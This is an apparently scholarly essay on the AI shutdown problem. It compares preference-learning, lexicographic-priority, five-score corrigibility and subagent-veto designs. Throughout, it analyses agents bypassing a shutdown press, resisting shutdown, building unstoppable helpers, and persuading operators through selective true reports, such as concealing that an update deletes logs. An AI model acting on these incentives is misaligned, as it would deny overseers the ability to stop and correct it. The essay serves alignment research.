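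The three answers from the reward-model example show the effect. Answer A scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, B scores 5 and 6, and A+ scores 9 and 4. If an annotator's weight on helpfulness averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, she picks A+ over A every time and A over B half the time. The formula gives a probability of Φ(1/1.2), or about 80%, that she picks A+ over B. If she chose between A+ and B twice, the probability that she would make the same choice both times is therefore 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

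By coincidence, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same rate for real annotators. Ten people compared pairs of responses from an AI assistant, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure doesn't show why they changed their minds, and it doesn't measure forced choice alone, because they could also answer "about the same". The researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had rated one response "much better", because the milder preferences were less consistent. That gives cleaner data but may also remove many of the hard choices.

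A standard reward model has no way to record that a choice was hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the resulting number doesn't determine how much the rater valued caution or brevity. Suppose developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the annotator's choices, using equally many comparisons of each pair:

| Pair | Annotator picks the first | Reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
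| **A+ against A** | 100% | 92% |
| **A+ against B** | 80% | 88% |
| **A against B** | 50% | 42% |

If we set B's score at 0, A+ gets 2.04 and A gets −0.34. The model ranks B above A even though the annotator chose each equally often, because A's losses to A+ lower its score. More data wouldn't help, since no set of scores can reproduce all three rates.

With three criteria, the pattern can be circular. Suppose that, from best to worst, the first criterion ranks three answers *x*, *y*, *z*, the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and the third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. If the annotator follows one criterion at random each time, she picks *x* over *y* two thirds of the time, and likewise *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a model with a single reward can't represent a cycle like this. If each pair were compared equally often, such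 a model would give all three answers the same score.

A machine that treated the fitted scores as certain would be sure that B is better than A. If it saw the annotator choose A half the time, it would conclude that she often makes mistakes and that it should choose B without asking her. A machine that was uncertain about the scores might still defer to her.

The proof applies only to people whose forced choices vary. Someone who always picks the shorter answer when a choice is hard would look consistent, and the machine would infer a preference for short answers. Language models, which now supply some preference labels, may behave more like this. When Hosseini and colleagues removed the "can't decide" option from their questions, almost all the models' undecided answers became "yes" instead of splitting evenly between "yes" and "no".

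### Letting people say that they cannot compare

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people choose more than one option. Someone who sees two answers can keep one or both, and keeping both means that neither is better. The machine then searches for several utility functions such that each rejected option is worse than a kept one on all of them.

In their demonstration, a simulated person had two utility functions over a range of options. Option 6.8 (9.47 and 3.05) scored higher on both functions than option 2.8 (7.25 and 1.79), so the person kept only 6.8. Option 5.2 (9.1 and 8.88) scored lower than 6.8 on the first function but higher on the second, so the person kept both. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the machine recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that preserve the order of the options. The method can therefore work, but the researchers had told the machine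 to look for two functions, and real people may not answer so neatly.

Current datasets tend to leave this information out. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared pairs of answers to legal questions on up to four criteria in a fixed order, and the first criterion on which the answers differed decided which was better. Ties were discarded, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. A fixed order never leaves two answers incomparable, so the data doesn't show when, for example, one answer is more faithful and the other more complete.

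Recording how strong a preference is doesn't solve the problem. The labelling instructions in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) define a preference as weak if the two responses are very similar. But incomparable answers can be very different. For example, one might be blunt but useful and the other cautious but vague. An annotator who couldn't rank them would have no accurate label to give.

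The choice of questions matters too. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original method of learning from human feedback trains several reward models and asks people about the pairs on which the models disagree most. This is efficient if the models disagree because they lack data, but it may also lead developers to ask many questions that people can't answer.

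### Telling a gap from noise

A person who says "I can't compare these" may have conflicting values, or may have a single scale of value and be unable to tell two close options apart. Benavoli and colleagues model the second case by assuming that the person keeps both options unless one is better by more than a threshold σ. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no underlying preference, and that the field does not yet have tools for telling how much an annotation reflects a genuine one.

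The ordinary small-improvement test can't separate conflicting values from a threshold. Suppose σ is 1 and three options are worth 5, 5.6 and 6.2. The person can tell that the third is better than the first but can't rank the second against either, which looks just like a gap. A stricter test improves one option twice, each time by enough for the person to notice. Each improvement adds more than σ, so the option gains more than 2σ in total. If it started within σ of its rival, it must now be noticeably better. A person who still can't compare the two has something other than a threshold, most likely a conflict of values.

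If annotators have to choose, developers can look at which comparisons they answer differently when asked again. If helpfulness and safety have equal weight, A+ is one point better overall than both A and B. An annotator whose only inconsistency was random error of a constant size would therefore pick A+ equally often against each. An annotator with conflicting values picks A+ every time against A but only 80% of the time against B, where helpfulness and safety favor different options. Developers would need repeated answers from the same person, because disagreement between people can produce the same pattern in pooled data.

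### Deferring to someone who has no ranking

Benavoli and colleagues extend their results to people with several utility functions. In this version, the person keeps the current arrangement unless the machine's proposal is better on every function. They claim that no alternative to deferring to a rational person has a higher expected value on every function.

This doesn't seem to be true in general. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to raise helpfulness by 3 and lower safety by 1, or to lower helpfulness by 1 and raise safety by 3. The person can't rank either result against the current arrangement, so if the machine defers, nothing changes. If it acts without asking, the expected gain is 1 on each criterion. The problem also arises with the normally distributed beliefs that Benavoli and colleagues use. If the gains on the two criteria are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard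 deviation of 1, deferring yields an expected gain of about 0.91 on each, while acting yields 1. The proof seems to treat the person as able to secure the better result on each criterion separately, which isn't possible when the criteria conflict.

This case has the same structure as the two holiday boxes. The person has no preference for the proposal, whatever the facts turn out to be, yet its averages are higher. The principle that Bales and colleagues defend would let the machine defer, since deferring never leads to a result the person likes less. But the principle would also let the machine act without asking.

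The original argument for deferring was that the person's decision reveals which option is better. It can't do so if the person has no ranking. Asking is still useful when the machine is uncertain whether the person can rank the options. Once they have said they can't, making them choose doesn't improve the outcome by the machine's measure, and makes it worse if choosing takes effort.

This is a serious weakness for shutdown. Suppose an operator can't rank finishing a job today against stopping to look for faults, and presses the button. In the off-switch game, a press is evidence that continuing would do harm. But this operator might have decided the other way an hour later, so the press is weak evidence about which option is better. If finishing the job had the higher average in the machine's own calculations, the machine would have a reason to bypass the operator.

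A better policy is to let the person choose, whether or not their choice is informative. The machine could discard any option that is worse by all of the person's standards, explain the trade-offs between the rest, and carry out the one they choose. It shouldn't count a later change of mind as a mistake. If the person doesn't answer, it should take the option that is easiest to reverse. A machine that only maximises the person's utility has no reason to follow this policy, because any of the remaining options is acceptable by that measure. Designers would have to add a separate reason to obey. Benavoli and colleagues do this for shutdown orders by giving those orders strict priority over the machine's other tasks.

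## Strict priority and vetoes as alternatives

Instead of leaving options unranked, a designer can rank the agent's criteria and give shutdown orders strict priority over the rest. The agent compares options on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

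Suppose an operator has told an agent to stop. The agent scores each option first on whether it obeys the order, and then on how well it accomplishes the agent's task.

| Option | Obedience | Task |
|---|---|---|
| **Save the work, then stop** | 1 | 3 |
| **Stop at once** | 1 | 2 |
| **Ignore the order** | 0 | 1,000 |

The agent ranks the options as shown, and it would rank them the same way if disobeying the order were worth a million. Its preferences are complete because the first criterion on which two options differ decides between them, and the agent is indifferent if they score the same on every criterion. But its preferences aren't Archimedean, because no gain on the task, however large, can make up for a loss of obedience.

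A single utility function can imitate this strict-priority agent if outcomes are certain and task scores have a limit. For example, adding 2,000 points for obedience gives the same ranking as the table. The imitation fails under uncertainty, because a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of obedience is worth only 0.002 points, and an agent with this bonus would give it up for any larger gain on its task. An agent with strict priorities would never make that trade, and no finite bonus can prevent it for every possible probability.

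### Putting the person's instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues argue that the shutdown problem calls for preferences of this kind. They describe each option by whether the agent shuts down and what it does about its task. They want an agent that never blocks a shutdown the person has ordered or causes one the person hasn't. They also want its preferences about the task and about shutdown to be independent of each other, so that an order to stop works like an emergency stop whatever the agent is doing.

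Given this independence and some standard assumptions, the utility of a pair is the sum of a value for shutting down or staying on and a value for the task. No fixed sum gives the agent they want. If task values range from 0 to 10, the agent reliably obeys an order to stop only if shutting down is worth over 10 points more than staying on. But it would then also shut down when nobody had asked it to. So the value of shutting down has to depend on the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues first try a bonus, γ, for doing what the person asked:

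| | Agent stays on | Agent shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| **Person says to carry on** | Task value + γ | Task value |
| **Person says to stop** | Task value | Task value + γ |

If the bonus for obeying, γ, is 15, an agent with one task always obeys, because it can gain at most 10 by disobeying. If ignoring the order would let it finish two tasks, it could gain 20, which is more than the bonus. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, and that number has no limit. An infinite bonus would give every way of obeying the same infinite value, so the agent couldn't tell a good way from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues solve this by putting the instruction on a level above the task.

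They would build in the top level and have the agent learn only the lower one from people's choices. If the training data didn't record what people had asked for, the agent would learn to favour whichever option people had chosen more often, shutting down or staying on. They leave the question of how to build such a utility into a real system for future work.

They suggest that a language model could also give its system prompt, which contains its developer's standing instructions, strict priority over requests from users. Current models don't reliably do this. Benavoli and colleagues point out that most of the models Schlatter and colleagues tested resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

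None of Thornley's theorems assumes Archimedean preferences, so dropping that assumption isn't enough to avoid their conclusions. Benavoli and colleagues in effect give up Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because their agent ranks blocking an instruction below every way of obeying it. But in their model the person has already given the instruction when the agent acts, so nothing at the top priority level discourages the agent from influencing what the instruction will be.

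### Nayebi's five scores

The computer scientist Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the ranking to more of what corrigibility involves. He uses a version of the off-switch game in which the agent and the person may each see only part of the situation, and the agent can also send messages. The agent gets five separate scores, from most to least important:

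1. **Deference.** It gets 1 for proposing an action and waiting for an answer, and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets 1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses up to 1 point for changing the expected scores on a set of side goals, such as keeping the power supply working.
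5. **Task.** It gets between −*B* and *B* for ordinary usefulness.

Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights and *c* is the smallest impact penalty above zero, the weights must decrease down the list and satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₄ > 2*B*α₅/*c*.

For example, if *B* is 10 and *c* is 0.1, weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 are enough. An agent that fails to wait loses 626 points and can gain at most 625 on the other scores. The weight on switch access doesn't appear in the conditions, because waiting never disables the switch in this game.

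Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent following the best policy under these weights always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has the least possible impact. It pursues the task only within those limits. This holds however the person behaves, but it doesn't ensure a good result. If every action does harm and the person approves them all, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm. To prove that people are no worse off on average, Nayebi also assumes that the person always switches the agent off when their evidence suggests that this is better, and that shutting down at the start isn't harmful on average.

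He extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, which inherit the same five scores. This addresses the worry about unstoppable helpers better than POST does, as long as the agent can't delegate to a system someone else has built. But the loss from a violation now has to exceed everything the agent could gain from it later. Weights alone can ensure this only if the agent is very impatient, valuing a reward one step away at less than half as much as the same reward now. Even at exactly half, a reward ten steps away would be worth less than a thousandth of its full value. If *c* is 0.1, the limit drops from one half to about 0.05.

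For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But every round after the first is later than some other round, so a cap on all later rewards would also shrink the penalties for violations in those rounds. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the patient agents that Thornley's Third Theorem is about.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary tampered-with agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. One limit he lists is that the available measures of honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but not yet for agents that use tools for hours. Designers also have to set the weights by hand, and the impact score doesn't yet cover open-ended actions such as writing code. Nayebi first described the work as "the first implementable framework for corrigibility". His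 revised version more fairly claims a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game".

### Two subagents with vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell, who had argued that subagents would contract away an agent's preferential gaps, later proposed using subagents to make an agent safe to shut down. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), they describe an agent with two subagents, one that values ordinary work and one that values shutting down properly. Either subagent can veto an action, in which case the agent takes a default one, such as doing nothing.

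The working subagent plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, and the shutdown subagent plans as if somebody will. Each treats the button's state as if it were set by something beyond the agent's influence. In causal notation, these assumptions are written do(unpressed) and do(pressed).

This differs from calculating expected utility given that nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues' agent had a reason to build an arm that would press its button after a bad coin toss, because the arm raised the agent's expected utility given no press from 5 to 10. Under do(unpressed), the button stays unpressed however the coin lands, so the expected utility is 5 with or without the arm and the agent has no reason to build it.

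The vetoes are meant to keep the agent able to change course. Left to itself, the working subagent might create a helper that nobody could stop. The shutdown subagent expects somebody to press the button, so it would probably find such a helper worse than the default and veto it. Wentworth and Lorell think the two would agree to a bet in which whichever is right about the button takes control once its state is known. Each is certain of winning, so each thinks it is giving up nothing. That certainty also means neither has anything to gain from a contract that rearranges which cases end in shutdown, the kind that threatened Thornley's proposal.

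One commenter pointed out that the agent's false assumptions would lead it to bet that the button's state has nothing to do with whether a person presses it, and so to lose money to anyone who knew better. Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent with accurate beliefs to handle such bets, but he didn't know whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button. The agent would also be reckless in the same way as a neutral agent. In Thornley's theft example, the working subagent expects $102 if it steals and $101 if it doesn't, because it ignores that stealing makes shutdown almost certain.

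The vetoes could also prevent useful work. If the shutdown subagent is content with doing nothing, it has no reason to agree to anything else. Another commenter described an investment that loses 1 in the first step and earns 10 in every later one. A subagent that expects shutdown at the second step sees only the loss. Wentworth replied that the shutdown subagent has its own utility function, which needn't count that loss. That is true, but designers then have to find a function that permits investments and still forbids helpers that can't be stopped. If people can stop an agent at any of a thousand moments, it would also need a subagent for each moment and another for the case where nobody stops it, each with a veto.

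The subagents also don't protect the button. The shutdown subagent assumes that somebody will press the button even if the agent has removed it, so this subagent has no reason to veto the removal. Wentworth agreed with this criticism. The proposal also assumes that the subagents bargain instead of attacking each other or acting on their own, and that designers can write both utility functions.

### A tiny risk to the top criterion

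Strict priority can stop an agent from doing anything useful. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an agent whose top priority is not to kill. The agent may refuse to drive to get a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

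Giving obedience strict priority over the task helps once an order has arrived, but an agent that plans ahead has to consider the chance that it will obey future orders. Almost anything it does could change this chance slightly, for example by using battery power that its radio might need. Strict priority favours a plan that achieves nothing and has a 99.9999% chance of obeying over one that does excellent work and has a 99.9998% chance. The task would affect the choice only when the chances were exactly equal, which would be rare.

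An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, but this can make the agent choose in circles. Suppose it ignores differences of up to 0.1 percentage points:

| Plan | Chance of obeying | Task |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 99.90% | 1 |
| **B** | 99.82% | 2 |
| **C** | 99.74% | 3 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B because of the task, but it prefers A to C because the difference in obedience is too large to ignore. A fixed floor avoids this cycle. If the agent treats every chance of obedience above 99.7% as good enough, it picks C. But designers then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and strict priority seemed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

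Under Nayebi's weighted sum, the agent will take some small risks. With the weights above, it loses 0.404 points on average by making a statement that is 99.9% likely to be true, so it will make the statement if doing so adds more than that to its expected task score. This is sensible, but it conflicts with his theorem that the agent never says anything false. His proof replaces the false statements with true ones, which an agent could do only if it knew which were false.

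His low-impact score is stricter, since even the smallest impact subtracts 20.1 points, while the best and worst task results differ by only 20. If the agent could choose what to propose, it would propose doing nothing unless some useful action left every side goal unaffected. Designers would have to pick side goals that ordinary work doesn't affect.

In Wentworth and Lorell's design, the shutdown subagent can veto an action that is even slightly worse for it than the default. But the working subagent can offer it something in return, so a small risk doesn't have to block the action.

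Preferential gaps cause the opposite problem. A neutral agent gives no weight to its chance of an early shutdown, so tiny changes in that chance never paralyse it. But it also ignores large changes, as in Thornley's example of the factory built on top of the only shutdown button.

### A mistake in the top criterion

The higher a criterion ranks, the more damage a mistake in it can do. Suppose an agent with strict priorities isn't sure whether an order to stop is genuine. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that the order is genuine, it stops, however much damage the interruption does, because stopping is more likely to be what the person wants. If it puts the chance at 49%, it carries on, even if ignoring a genuine order would be disastrous. Designers could move this threshold by treating a missed order as worse than a needless stop, but the agent would still ignore the stakes of the particular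 task. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that people make mistakes only about the lower level, since the shutdown instruction is simple.

Nayebi allows for mistakes in all five scores. He proves that the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the agent's errors in learning the scores and in planning. This limit depends on the largest error in any possible situation, which is much harder to keep small than the average error that developers usually measure.

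Larger weights don't remove the problem, because they also magnify errors. Suppose the learned deference score can be wrong by 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, and *c* is 0.1. Nayebi's upper limit on the probability of a violation is then above 60%, whatever the weights. The true probability could be far lower, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that.

The two-subagent design depends on both subagents and the operators agreeing on what counts as pressing the button. If they disagree, the wrong subagent may win the bet and take control. Each subagent does have a reason to want an accurate reading of whatever it takes the button to be, because it expects that reading to be in its favour.

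A training error in a deliberate gap would probably leave the agent with some preference for a later shutdown. If that preference were weak, the agent would resist only when resisting interfered little with its work. This failure is more gradual than one caused by a mistake at the top of a strict ranking. But the language models that Cullen and colleagues trained often gave up points to delay shutdown.

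### Influencing which instruction people give

An agent that always obeys orders may still try to influence which orders it gets. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an operator will order a shutdown. The agent's work is worth 2 if the order comes and 10 if it doesn't. The agent can cut the chance of an order to 10% by choosing which true facts to report, but the effort lowers the value of its work by 1 either way.

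| Design | Leave the operator alone | Persuade the operator | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict priority for obedience** | 6 | 8.2 | Persuades |
| **Nayebi's five scores** | 6 | 8.2 | Persuades |
| **Two subagents** | 10 and 2 | 9 and 1 | Leaves the operator alone |
| **Neutrality+, equal scales** | 12 | 10 | Leaves the operator alone |

The agent with strict priorities obeys whatever the operator says, so its two options rank equally on obedience. It then chooses the option with the higher expected task value, which is to persuade the operator, because this raises that value from 6 to 8.2. Holtman (2019) describes a similar risk in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. Agents that learn from correction have an incentive to manipulate people into making amendments that remove obstacles to a higher score.

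The row for Nayebi's design assumes that the options also tie on his first four scores. He recognises that a true message can leave out something crucial, and relies on the low-impact score to limit the harm. But among messages that tie on the higher-priority scores, his agent picks the one that leads to the best task result, given how the person is likely to respond. The agent could accurately report that an update fixes a security fault without mentioning that it deletes the logs.

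The other two designs avoid this because neither considers how likely the order is. If the shutdown subagent assigns the results the values in the table, persuasion is a loss of 1 for each of the two subagents. Neutrality+ adds the values for the two cases, which gives a loss of 2. If persuasion took no effort, both designs would permit it.

Wentworth and Lorell's device differs from Neutrality when an agent can commit itself in advance. Thornley's neutral agent would build a free robot that resists shutdown if a coin toss goes well, because this raises its expected earnings given a late shutdown. Under do(unpressed), the agent keeps running however the coin lands, so it expects its first $2 plus an even chance of another $3, or $3.50 in total, with or without the robot. Wentworth and Lorell's device therefore removes the incentive to build the robot, but only if the subagents keep planning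 as if their false assumptions were true.

None of these designs clearly leads an agent to repair a broken button. Nayebi's switch-access score penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, including an improvement. An agent that raised this probability from 10% to 90% would lose 0.8 points before weighting. Penalising only reductions would remove this penalty, though the agent would still need a reason to make the repair.

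Designers can combine strict priority with gaps, since lexicographic orders can include incomplete preferences, as Benavoli and colleagues note. An agent could put obedience to any order it has received first and use Neutrality+ for everything else. In the example above, its options would tie on obedience, and it would then leave the operator alone because 12 is more than 10. Neutrality+ would remove the agent's reason to spend effort on preventing people from giving orders.
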